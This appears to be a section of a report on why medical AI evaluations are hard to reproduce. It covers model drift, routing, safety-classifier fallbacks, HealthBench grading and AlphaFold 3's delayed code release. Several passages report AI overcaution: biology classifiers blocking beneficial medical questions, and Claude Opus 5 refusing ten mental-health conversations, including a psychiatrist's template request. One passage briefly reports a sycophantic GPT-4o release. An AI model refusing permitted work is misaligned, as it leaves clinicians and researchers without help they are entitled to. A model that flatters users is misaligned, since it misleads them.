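A little algebra shows why this comparison works. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p₁ on one date and p₂ on another. As with the imaginary models A and B, two runs on the same date differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). Two runs from different dates differ with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtract the average of the two same-date figures from the between-date figure, and what remains is

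(p₁ − p₂)²

This measure is zero if the model's chance of a right answer has not changed, however noisy its answers are. Averaged over many questions, it also shows changes that cancel out in the total score. But it requires at least two runs on each date, and few medical studies have them.

In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026) put 191 questions from the UK's medical licensing assessment to the ChatGPT website with "GPT-4" selected, once in June 2023 and once in December 2024. With answer options, the score rose from 168 (88.0%) to 179 (93.7%). Without options, it rose from 130 to 156.

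They compared the two dates with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose mark changed. If the changes were due to chance alone, about as many marks should improve as worsen. The reported p-value of 0.027 for the multiple-choice version is consistent with 16 improvements and five losses. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overall rise, even with a single run per date, but we can't tell which of the 21 changes were lasting.

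The p-value of 1.00 that the paper reports for the version without options must be a mistake. The test gives that value only if gains and losses are practically equal, but here gains exceeded losses by 26. The correct value is about 0.01 or lower, however the changes were distributed.

Even a real improvement might not come from a better model. Web browsing was on, and the practice papers and their answers were freely available online, so ChatGPT may have become better at finding them. Baskaran and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that they cannot separate the effect of model updates from random variation and other causes. Yet their abstract presents the rise as a sign that the company's updates improve clinical reasoning, which is a stronger claim than the study design supports.

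Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues (2025) provide weaker evidence of change in *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*. They asked ChatGPT 51 true-or-false and 51 multiple-choice questions on three dates.

| Correct answers (of 51) | Day 0 | Day 15 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 47 | 47 | 50 |
| Multiple choice | 46 | 47 | 43 |

They interpret the later decline on multiple-choice questions as drift. Between day 15 and day 180, seven answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If each of the ten changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Scores on the true-or-false questions rose, which also does not support a general decline.

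Ozturk and colleagues also point to a kappa of only 0.18 for the multiple-choice answers. But accuracy on days 15 and 180 was so high that about 79% of the marks would match by chance, so kappa is low even though 80% did match. Asking every question a few more times on each of the three days would have shown how much of the remaining change was noise.

A chatbot's documented model version sometimes changes while its name stays the same. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* (Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues, 2026) compared the treatments three chatbots chose for 12 thyroid patients in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed seven of its choices, but the version tested was 1.0 Pro in the first round and 2.5 Pro in the second. Copilot changed five and ChatGPT four. The study lists only GPT-3.5 for ChatGPT, but OpenAI had opened GPT-4o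 to free users between the two rounds, so that label may be wrong for the second. Because each chatbot was run only once per date, the study can't show whether the changes came from model updates or chance.

### Different models on the same day

A name can also cover several models at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request, based partly on the question's complexity and the user's wording. OpenAI kept training the router on users' behaviour. Once users reached their usage limit, smaller versions of both models answered the remaining questions. A physician who typed 200 cases into the website could therefore have tested up to four models, with the last cases going to the smaller versions. Software developers could choose a reasoning model directly through the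 API.

ChatGPT worked this way in August 2025, but OpenAI already planned to merge the models, so it may work differently today. In papers from that period, a result for "GPT-5" on the website reflects the router's choices, and a second team with a different usage limit could not have reproduced those choices even on the same day.

OpenAI also replaced models within ChatGPT without renaming them. In 2025 it deployed a new version of GPT-4o, found that it was sycophantic (too ready to agree with users), and rolled it back. It also changed the system prompt of the version that remained. A study of GPT-4o for emotional support at that time could have tested a version that agreed with patients far more readily than the one before or after it.

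### Flagged medical questions

Safety filters are now another way for the model to change. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, current Claude models include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and can stop the model from answering. One category covers dangerous biology, and Anthropic warns that beneficial life sciences work can also trigger it. Anthropic added a biology classifier to Claude Opus 5.5 that Opus 5 did not have, so requests from a medical script that worked on Opus 5 may be refused on Opus 5.5.

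When a model declines a request, the result depends on the product. The API normally returns a refusal, formatted as a successful response and often containing no text, so a script that doesn't check for refusals may record the blank as a wrong answer. Researchers can instead turn on a fallback, which passes the request to another Claude model. In the chat product, users can opt into automatic switching, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

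Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced such switches by about 85% in the company's tests. It gives interpreting lab results and asking about symptoms as examples of uses that would now trigger far fewer switches. A study that put such questions to Fable 5 in the chat product before that date may have mostly measured the fallback model. The same study run after the update would have tested Fable 5 itself much more often, under the same model name. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5 after the update.

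Fallbacks can also distort comparisons within a study, because the classifier does not select cases at random. If it mainly flags questions about infections and poisoning, the fallback model answers those and the requested model answers the rest. Differences in accuracy between diseases could then come partly from differences between the two models.

Unlike a silent update, an API fallback is recorded. Each response includes the name of the model that answered, and a marker shows where one model handed over to another. Researchers have to save this information for every reply, and they can easily miss part of it. When a reply is sent as it is being written, the classifier can interrupt it halfway. The fallback model then continues from the partial text, but the name at the start of the response is still that of the first model. After a switch, Anthropic can also send later turns of the same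 conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns have no handover marker because no model declined them.

Evaluation software can do some of this work. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* documents how Inspect, the testing tool of the UK's AI Security Institute, records which model produced each answer. It also states that fallbacks, in which a different model answers a flagged question, work only on Anthropic's own API. On the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Inspect ignores the setting and displays a warning. Two teams could therefore run the same script on the same Claude model and get different results for a flagged question, with the team on Anthropic's API receiving another model's answer and the team on a cloud service receiving a refusal.

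## HealthBench: a medical benchmark scored by a closed model

Most of the studies described so far tested closed models. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, also uses one, GPT-4.1, to grade the answers. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. After that date, a hospital can still put HealthBench's questions to a new model, but it can't grade the answers with the model that produced the published scores.

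### From a conversation to a score

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The benchmark contains 5,000 medical conversations in 49 languages. Each ends with a message from a patient or clinician, and the model being tested writes the next reply. Doctors wrote the criteria for judging the replies. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation.

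Each criterion carries points, positive for something a good reply should contain and negative for a fault. The grader receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and decides only whether the reply meets that criterion. A script then computes

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a patient asks whether to stop a blood thinner before having a tooth pulled. The criteria give 4 points for telling the patient to ask the prescriber first, 3 for asking which drug it is and 3 for describing signs of serious bleeding. A reply that meets the first two criteria earns 7 of 10 points and scores 0.70. But if its only attempt at the second was "let your dentist know what you take", the grader might decide on another run that this doesn't count as asking which drug, and the score would fall to 0.40.

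Because of the negative points, a reply can score below zero. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten of them and returned no text. One came from a psychiatrist who wanted a template for an evaluation note, and the empty reply scored −0.267. With the refusals counted, the model scored 0.620 overall and ranked third. Without them, it scored 0.631 and would have ranked first, although the top five models are too close to separate statistically.

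The benchmark's score is the average over all conversations, and a negative average is set to zero. Most publications multiply this score by 100. OpenAI also reports scores on two subsets. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 general criteria.

### Random errors and steady leanings

The standard grader runs at a temperature of 0.5, so its verdicts can vary between runs. This variation has little effect on the overall benchmark score. Reversing the verdict on that three-point criterion changes one reply's score by 30 points but the average over 5,000 conversations by 0.006 points, and errors in random directions largely cancel.

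*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had GPT-4.1 grade a full set of HealthBench answers again on another day, at temperature zero. The winner changed in some comparisons between two answers, but the study's overall conclusions held. In benchmarks for AI agents, *Benchmark Factory* (2026) found that up to one verdict in six flipped between identical grading runs. But repeating the grading explained almost none of the variation in scores, while the choice of grader explained 11% to 24%. If a grader is slightly too generous on every conversation, the average score will be too high no matter how many conversations are graded.

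Comparing a grader with doctors is one way to look for such a leaning. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, ran OpenAI's published test of this on an open model, Gemma-4-31B. In the test, the grader gives 29,511 verdicts of "met" or "not met", and two to five doctors have also given a verdict in each case. The score is macro F1, which averages the accuracy on each of the two verdicts so that a grader can't do well by always choosing the more common one. Gemma scored 0.698, and the doctors scored 0.672 when measured against their colleagues.

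This is a modest standard, since the doctors often disagreed. The test also covers only the general consensus criteria. It does not measure how well any grader applies the thousands of criteria that doctors wrote for particular conversations, and these criteria make up most of the benchmark.

HealthBench has a separate measure, called worst-at-k, for variation in the tested model's answers. It is the lowest score among k answers to each question, averaged over all questions. Suppose a model gives a reply worth 0.80 nine times out of ten and a reply worth 0.20 the tenth time. Its average is 0.74, but among 16 attempts there is an 81% chance of at least one bad reply, so its worst-at-16 score is about 0.31. Inconsistent grading also lowers worst-at-k, even when the errors cancel out in the plain average, because the lowest score may belong to a good reply that the grader happened to mark down.

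### What OpenAI has said about a successor

In its list of shutdowns, OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1. This is general advice to customers, and OpenAI has not presented Luna as the new HealthBench grader.

The company has already changed the benchmark in other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) introduced an "updated implementation" in April and used it to recompute the scores of earlier models. The card's health section does not name the grader. OpenAI originally published scores of 67.2 on the full benchmark and 46.2 on the Hard subset for GPT-5 with reasoning. The recomputed scores for GPT-5 are 63.1 and 41.6. Some of the drop could come from changes to GPT-5 itself, because the card used the latest versions of older models for its comparisons.

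The same card started to correct for length, since a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion:

adjusted score = score − b × (length − 2,000) / 500

Length is the average number of characters per reply, and b is 2.99 points for HealthBench and 3.92 for the Hard subset. GPT-5's replies averaged 2,904 characters, which lowers its score by 5.4 points to 57.7. The card gives the lengths, so readers can reverse this correction, but they can't reverse the change of implementation. The correction also changes rankings. GPT-5.1 scored 1.1 points higher than GPT-5 before the correction and 6.8 points lower after it, because GPT-5.1's replies were much longer.

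In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) recommended a different benchmark, HealthBench Professional, for measuring further progress. OpenAI believes that the strongest models are approaching a noise ceiling on the original, a level above which scores mostly reflect noise. Consistent with this, the length-adjusted score fell from 57.7 to 57.0 on HealthBench between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but rose from 46.2 to 60.5 on HealthBench Professional. The recommendation doesn't help anyone who wants to compare a new model with the older ones, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, that already have scores on the original.

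Published figures can change even when the grader stays the same. According to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench values on 22 September, 19 days after publication, to correct a misconfigured evaluation.

### The same answers under other graders

Flathers and colleagues stored one reply per conversation from each of their 20 models and had three graders each score the same replies. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models.

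| Model under test | GPT-4.1 as grader | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini minus GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.0 | 58.6 | 69.5 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8 | 58.2 | 68.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 55.6 | 53.2 | 64.7 | 9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.4 | 51.8 | 65.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.3 | 46.2 | 59.2 | 10.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.5 | 12.9 | 27.3 | 14.8 |

The rankings hardly changed. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and the reported rank correlation of 0.947 means that GPT-4.1 and Gemini ordered only five of them differently. One of those pairs was Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3. But the scores changed a great deal. A team that switched from GPT-4.1 to Gemini as the grader without disclosing it would appear to have improved its model by about 11 points.

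Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found even larger gaps for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at low reasoning effort.

| Grader | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's own run) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

In the first row, the graders scored different answers, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the grader's effect. In the other two rows, they scored the same answers, and the results still differ by up to 15.8 points. Gemma gave higher scores than GPT-4.1 on the full set and lower scores on the consensus criteria, so Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that no single constant can convert one grader's scores into another's.

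Graders differ much less when they have an explicit answer key. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive model configurations mark open-ended exam answers, and the choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Reliability dropped sharply when Lin removed the official answers from the marking instructions. Many HealthBench criteria have no official answer because they concern whether a reply was clear or cautious enough.

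Researchers also worry that a grader favours models from its own company. In the *Peer Review File* of Vishwanath and colleagues' *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2026), a reviewer argued that an OpenAI benchmark with an OpenAI grader would favour OpenAI's GPT-5. The team replaced the grader, GPT-4.1, with a majority vote among models from three companies. It also had 12 clinicians rate answers to 100 real clinical questions without knowing which system had written them.

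In the mental-health data, this kind of favouritism was close to zero. Gemini scored Google's models 12.2 points higher than the other graders did, but it scored models higher in general, and correcting for that left a difference of only 0.6 points. The corrected difference for GPT-4.1 was 0.4 points.

Training can give a model an advantage with a particular grader, though. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared models that had been rewarded in training for high scores from a particular grader. When the HealthBench grader changed from GPT-4o mini to GLM-5.3-Flash, a model trained with GPT-4o as its grader lost 5.1 points, while one trained with DeepSeek-v3.1 lost 0.7. The reviewer's concern is therefore reasonable for any model trained using a close relative of the benchmark's grader.

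### Linking old scores to new ones

Scores that GPT-4.1 has already given stay comparable with each other after January, provided they come from the same version of the benchmark. Researchers can place a new model on the same scale only if they have a set of stored answers that both GPT-4.1 and the new grader have marked.

The mental-health scores allow a trial of this. If we simply add the average difference of 10.9 points to each GPT-4.1 score, we miss Gemini's actual score by up to 3.9 points. A straight line fitted to the 20 pairs of scores does better:

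Gemini score ≈ 17.3 + 0.87 × GPT-4.1 score

It comes within 1.5 points for every model. The slope is below 1 because weaker models fail more criteria, so a lenient grader raises their scores more. Ignoring negative points, a grader that accepts one in five of the criteria GPT-4.1 rejected adds 8 points to a score of 60 and 16 points to a score of 20.

An error of 1.5 points is small compared with the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Kimi K2.6, but it is larger than the 1.2-point spread among the five best models under GPT-4.1. The error was also measured on the same models used to fit the line, so a proper test would leave some models out of the fit and predict their scores. Because Gemma's bias differed between the general and the specific criteria, a link for the whole benchmark should treat the two kinds of criteria separately.

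| Scores to compare | Comparable? |
|---|---|
| Two models, both marked by GPT-4.1 under the same version | Yes, also after the shutdown |
| Raw and length-adjusted scores | Yes, if the average reply length is known |
| OpenAI's figures from before and after the April update | Only through models that it recomputed |
| A GPT-4.1 score and a new grader's score | Only through answers that both have marked |
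| Rankings under two graders | Mostly, if the models are several points apart |

Flathers and colleagues have published their stored replies and all the grades, so anyone can compare a future grader with GPT-4.1 on those 610 conversations. For the other 4,390, someone has to publish replies with GPT-4.1's verdicts, and GPT-4.1 can only produce new verdicts until it is shut down. The full benchmark takes at least 48,562 grading requests per tested model. Flathers and colleagues also repeated OpenAI's test of GPT-4.1 on the Hard subset, which will soon be impossible. Using the original grader settings, they got 15.7, where OpenAI had published 16.

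### Requirements and defaults

Benchmark maintainers can rarely enforce their settings, so many of their rules are only defaults in the code. HealthBench's standard setup runs the tested model at a temperature of 0.7 and GPT-4.1 as grader at 0.5. Flathers and colleagues set both temperatures to zero where the models allowed it. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used a different grader at 0.1. Vishwanath and colleagues used three graders and only 500 of the conversations. All three studies disclosed these choices, but a reader who sees only their HealthBench results might compare them directly.

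MedAgentBench specifies one attempt at temperature zero. The rerun of its tasks showed that a single attempt can hide inconsistent orders. The newest Claude models also no longer accept a temperature of zero.

Other benchmarks depend less on one grader. MedHELM, a large collection of medical tests led by researchers at Stanford, uses a jury of three models to score open-ended answers. A jury evens out its members' biases, but a closed model on it can still be retired. The Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark uses exam-style questions with fixed answers, which need no grader model. They do need a parser to extract the answers, and its rules can affect scores as much as a grader's bias. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found that their training raised one model's score on four sets of medical exam questions by 4.9 points when the answers were scored with a strict parser, but by only 1.7 with a lenient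 one.

Two projects have gone further to keep the grader constant or record how it was used. *Benchmark Factory* treats the grader as part of the benchmark and requires new pass marks whenever the grader changes. Its grader is GPT-5.5, so this arrangement can last only as long as OpenAI offers that model. Flathers and colleagues recorded the model snapshots, settings and prompts for every run, along with digital fingerprints that reveal any change to the grading instructions or the list of conversations. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an independent version of the benchmark with open code, lets other teams run the test without OpenAI's software, but they still need a grader.

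Reviewers can demand details that maintainers only suggest. One of Vishwanath's reviewers asked for the prompts, seeds and generation settings, and the team added details to the manuscript, including the temperature of zero, the seed of 62, the months of access and the exact GPT-5.2 snapshot. The revision had also replaced GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so the reviewer asked the team to address that change too.

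## Papers published before their code: AlphaFold 3 and clinical AI

A reviewer persuaded Vishwanath and colleagues to report their settings before their HealthBench paper came out. Other researchers publish first and release their code months later, or only promise to release it, a practice called deferred code release. The best-known case is AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the 3D shapes of proteins and the molecules attached to them. It is not a language model, and doctors do not use it to treat patients, but the dispute over it showed how a leading journal applies its rule on code when a company wants to keep its code private.

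### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a related drug development company, published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. DeepMind had released the code for the previous version, AlphaFold 2. The new paper instead came with pseudocode, which describes the algorithm but cannot be run, and a website where researchers could request predictions for non-commercial work.

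The AlphaFold 3 website allowed 10 predictions a day at first and 20 later. It accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so researchers could not enter a new drug candidate, although much of the excitement was about drugs. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* reported that the model was 50% more accurate than the best traditional methods on PoseBusters, a benchmark for predicting how small molecules bind to proteins.

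Readers could check part of that claim by rescoring AlphaFold 3's benchmark predictions, which were in the paper's supplement. But nobody outside the two companies could generate those predictions or try molecules that weren't in the benchmark. The predictions also came from a version of the model trained on structures released up to September 2019 instead of September 2021, so that its training data could not include the answers. A full check would have required that version too.

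*Nature*'s policy required authors to make code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications", as *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024) pointed out. On 14 May, ten scientists sent the journal an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues). It objected that the daily limit and the fixed list made the main claims impossible to verify, and that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*, he told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised paper before it appeared. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by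 the end of May.

The letter had just over 500 signatures when the companies behind AlphaFold 3 announced on the social network X that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months.

*Nature* defended publishing the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code. Its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*) that the journal allows exceptions and considers biosecurity and ethics when it grants them. It then asks for alternatives such as pseudocode. In an unsigned editorial on 22 May, *Nature* added that private companies fund most of the world's research but publish little of it in peer-reviewed journals, so journals should work with them. It promised to update the paper once the code was released.

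DeepMind released the code and weights on 11 November 2024, 187 days after publication and just within the promised six months. In *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, Goddard (2024) told other researchers that the licence excluded commercial use and that they had to apply for the weights, which took two to three days. On 27 November, *Nature* published a short notice linking to the release, *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024). *Addendum* describes the released code as inference code, which runs a trained model but cannot train a new one.

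The delay limited how outside researchers could test AlphaFold 3. Every two years, research groups test their methods in CASP, a contest to predict unpublished protein structures. Elofsson notes in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that AlphaFold 3 was available only through its website during the 2024 round. Elofsson could still evaluate its predictions, so restricted access did allow some independent testing.

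Other questions require retraining the model, which a website does not allow. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University and his colleagues had rebuilt AlphaFold 2 in a form that others could retrain. They found that it still predicted the rough shape of one common protein structure, the beta sheet, after training only on another, the alpha helix. An experiment like that requires training code, which the November release did not provide either. By June, GEN reported, AlQuraishi's group had already begun to rebuild AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode.

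### Should *Nature* have made an exception?

DeepMind held back the code for commercial reasons. Pushmeet Kohli, one of its research heads, said the company wanted scientists to benefit without harming Isomorphic's drug business. The best argument for publishing papers before their code is that if journals refused them, companies could announce their models on their own websites, with no review and perhaps no pseudocode. *Nature* relied on this argument in its editorial.

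A reviewer who cannot run a model has to take its results on trust. Dunbrack could judge the methods and the reported numbers, but could not check whether the software produced them. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford University wrote that companies are free to keep their products secret, but that a paper without the means to verify it is at best a white paper. Other critics accused *Nature* of a double standard, since it expects academics to share their code. James Fraser, who signed the open letter, wrote on the day of the editorial that readers still could not reproduce the paper's figures (Fraser (2024), in *AlphaFold3 Validation and the Role of Journals*).

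The safety argument is weaker in this case. Skipper mentioned biosecurity, but John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly said that more than 50 experts had been consulted and that the benefits far outweighed the small added risk. DeepMind then released the weights after six months, which would be hard to justify if they were dangerous. Johnson adds that DeepMind had already handled a similar concern differently with AlphaMissense, a model that assesses genetic mutations, by publishing the source code and withholding other parts of the model.

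Commercial and safety concerns are both good reasons to limit who receives the code, but neither explains why *Nature* could not have arranged confidential access for three or four reviewers. The journal could also have printed a release date in the paper, since a post on X did not bind DeepMind. The critics therefore have the better case on peer review. It is harder to settle whether the public should have had the code in May or in November, because requiring an earlier release might have kept the paper out of a journal.

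### The mammography dispute

A similar dispute had appeared in *Nature* in 2020 over an AI system for breast cancer screening. McKinney and colleagues at Google Health reported that the system outperformed radiologists in some tests. They did not release the training code because it depended heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware, and they considered their written description sufficient for others to replicate the work.

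Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, checked that description. They looked for six training settings for each of the system's three models, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model. Of the 16 settings that applied, eight were missing and one was unclear. They asked for the code, even if outsiders could not run it as it stood, and for small artificial examples showing how to process new images. If privacy ruled out sharing the mammograms, Google could release the model's predictions and the correct labels so that others could redo the statistics.

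McKinney and colleagues supplied the missing settings and defended the rest of their decision:

- Most of the code built on software that Google had already made public, and the remainder mainly moved data around its own computers.
- Regulators commonly treat such a system as a medical device, so unrestricted release could lead to misuse and leave questions of liability open.
- A trained model can reveal information about the patients whose images it learned from.
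- Researchers could apply for access to the larger of the two image collections, which came from Britain, but the American one was not Google's to share.
- Companies need to earn money from medical technology if they are to keep developing it.

The second and third points are serious objections to publishing the trained model, but they have little bearing on the training code, which contains no patient data and does not make diagnoses. The exchange also undermined the claim that a written description was enough, because the group had thought its description was complete when half the settings were missing.

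### What code adds when the model is closed

A team that tests a closed model has a script that prepares each request and processes each reply, and it can normally release that script without exposing anyone's product. The team has no weights to publish and usually no training code.

The script shows exactly what the model received, whereas a methods section may quote the instructions but leave out the rest of the prompt. If the system uses retrieval, it looks up documents and adds passages from them to the prompt, so every case gets a different prompt. Another team then needs the search settings and a copy of the documents as they were at the time, because medical guidelines change.

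The script also shows what happened to replies that didn't fit the expected format. Suppose the hospital researcher's parser can read 186 of the model's 200 replies about blood thinners, and 172 of those are right. The accuracy is 92.5% if she leaves out the 14 unreadable replies, and 86% if she counts them as wrong.

| Rule for the 14 unreadable replies | Right | Counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
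| Count them as wrong | 172 | 200 | 86.0% |
| Leave them out | 172 | 186 | 92.5% |
| Ask again until the parser can read them (nine turn out right) | 181 | 200 | 90.5% |

All three rules are defensible, and choosing between them changes the result by 6.5 points with the same model. If a paper reports only "90.5% accuracy", a second team can't tell which rule to follow.

### AMIE and MAI-DxO

Large clinical systems have many more such steps. AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, makes three model calls before each reply. The first summarises the patient's symptoms and lists possible diagnoses, the second drafts an answer, and the third revises it for accuracy, empathy and format. Each call uses the previous call's output, so a small change to the first call's instructions can alter every later output.

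*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians in text conversations with actors who played 159 patients. Its data statement links to the 14 patient scenarios from Britain and lists others as available on request. But Google built AMIE by further training its PaLM 2 model for medical dialogue, and another team could not repeat the test without access to AMIE, even with every scenario and prompt.

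Google shared much more from its next large test. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) includes AMIE's output for all 120 scenarios in a machine-readable file. Other specialists can grade AMIE's answers themselves, even if Google never runs that version again. They can't check the comparison with physicians in the same way, because the paper includes the physicians' output and the ratings for only two scenarios.

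The same project produced RxQA, a set of 600 questions about medicines. Google published the half based on American drug labels on GitHub. Licensing rules prevented it from publishing the other half, which is based on the British National Formulary, so researchers have to request those questions from the formulary's publisher. An older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, drafted and filtered the questions before pharmacists revised them. Researchers don't need that model to use the American half, because the finished questions are public.

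Microsoft's MAI-DxO raises a different problem, because software also plays part of the patient's role. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a system must ask questions and order tests, each at a price. MAI-DxO does this by simulating a panel of clinicians with different roles. A component called the Gatekeeper supplies the answers, and one called the Judge decides whether the final diagnosis is right.

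If MAI-DxO orders a test that the original case did not include, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, so two runs could work from different findings for the same patient. To reproduce a score, a second team needs the instructions and model versions for the panel, the Gatekeeper and the Judge. To explain why two runs reached different diagnoses, it also needs the saved conversations, which show whether the panel reasoned differently or received different test results.

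### How often authors share code

Three reviews have measured code sharing in medical AI, each using a different definition. Wu and colleagues searched the text of PubMed papers for links to four common code-sharing services. For *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (2025), Lee, Lee and colleagues had two radiologists examine every AI model developed in papers published by five leading radiology journals in 2022. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) is an ongoing review of software that extracts facts from reports of clinical studies.

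| Review | Papers | What counted as sharing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2,082 from PubMed, 2018 to 2024 | A link in the text | under 20% |
| Lee and colleagues | 113 on deep learning | Training code | 22% |
| Lee and colleagues, *Radiology* only | 21 on deep learning | Code | 67% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 117 on data extraction | A link to code, or prompts and parameters | 42% |

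A text search misses some papers that share code and wrongly flags others that don't. Wu and colleagues checked 30 papers by hand, and their figures imply that seven shared code. The search found five of those seven and wrongly flagged two others, so its total was right only because the errors cancelled out. It also counted links to code that was incomplete or didn't run. An earlier study that Lee and colleagues cite suggests that unusable code is common. Of 218 AI papers in the journals of the Radiological Society of North America, 73 shared code, but only 24 shared code that others could use to replicate the work.

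*Radiology* was the only one of the five journals that required authors to disclose code. Fourteen of its 21 deep-learning papers did so, which suggests that a requirement helps but does not ensure disclosure. None of the five journals required the trained model, which may be why few papers provided one that others could run. Two of the 21 *Radiology* papers (10%) did, compared with 11 of 92 (12%) in the other four journals.

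*Nature*'s rule, as the journal applied it in 2024, also covers code but lets editors grant exceptions. *Radiology*'s narrower requirement would suit studies of closed models quite well, because the researchers own the code but not the model. Lee and colleagues warn that stricter rules could drive companies to publish on preprint sites, where no journal can impose conditions. They recommend that authors who can't share a model or its code provide a public demonstration website, or at least give a reason.

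Thirteen of the papers in Schmidt and colleagues' review relied on zero-shot prompting, which means giving a model instructions without worked examples. These papers needed little conventional code, so the reviewers accepted prompts and parameters instead, but seven of the 13 still did not provide enough. With so few papers, the true share that fall short could be anywhere between about 29% and 77%. Even so, this is a poor result, because prompts and parameters often fit on one page. Among the papers that the review added in its previous update, before language models became common in this field, 83% had shared code.

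### Promises made to reviewers

Some authors who submit a paper without code promise reviewers that they will share it later. In *Commitment Checklist*, Chen and Gurevych (2026) used language models to find such promises in authors' replies to reviewers at two AI conferences and to check the final papers for the promised changes. Authors did not keep about 24% of 84,739 promises at ICLR 2025 and about 27% of 4,320 at EMNLP 2024.

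Missing code or data made up 4.8% of the broken promises at ICLR (roughly 970 cases) and 2.9% at EMNLP (roughly 34). The audit doesn't report how many promises of code the authors made in total, so these numbers don't show how often they break such promises. Some may also have released the code later without mentioning it in the paper. The language models' judgements matched human reference answers only about three-quarters of the time, and neither conference is medical.

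Chen and Gurevych do not assume bad faith, since authors often have little time between acceptance and the final version. They propose an automatic checklist that would remind authors of every promise before publication, at an estimated cost of less than three cents per paper. A medical journal could use the checklist to catch missing code before publication, when it can still delay the paper and has much more influence over the authors.

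### When the code arrives after the model has gone

People who wanted AlphaFold 3's code waited six months, but in November they could still test the model described in the paper. With a closed language model, the same delay can make that test impossible if the model is retired before the code is released. Suppose the hospital researcher and her colleagues use Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic plans to retire in January 2027, and promise their code within six months of publication.

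| Date | Event | Can a second team get the code? | Can it call the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | The team tests 200 discharge notes | No | Yes |
| 1 July 2026 | It submits the paper | No | Yes |
| 9 November 2026 | The journal accepts it | No | Yes |
| 23 November 2026 | Anthropic announces the retirement | No | Yes |
| 15 December 2026 | The paper appears | No | Yes |
| 22 January 2027 | Anthropic retires the model | No | No |
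| 15 June 2027 | The team releases its code | Yes | No |

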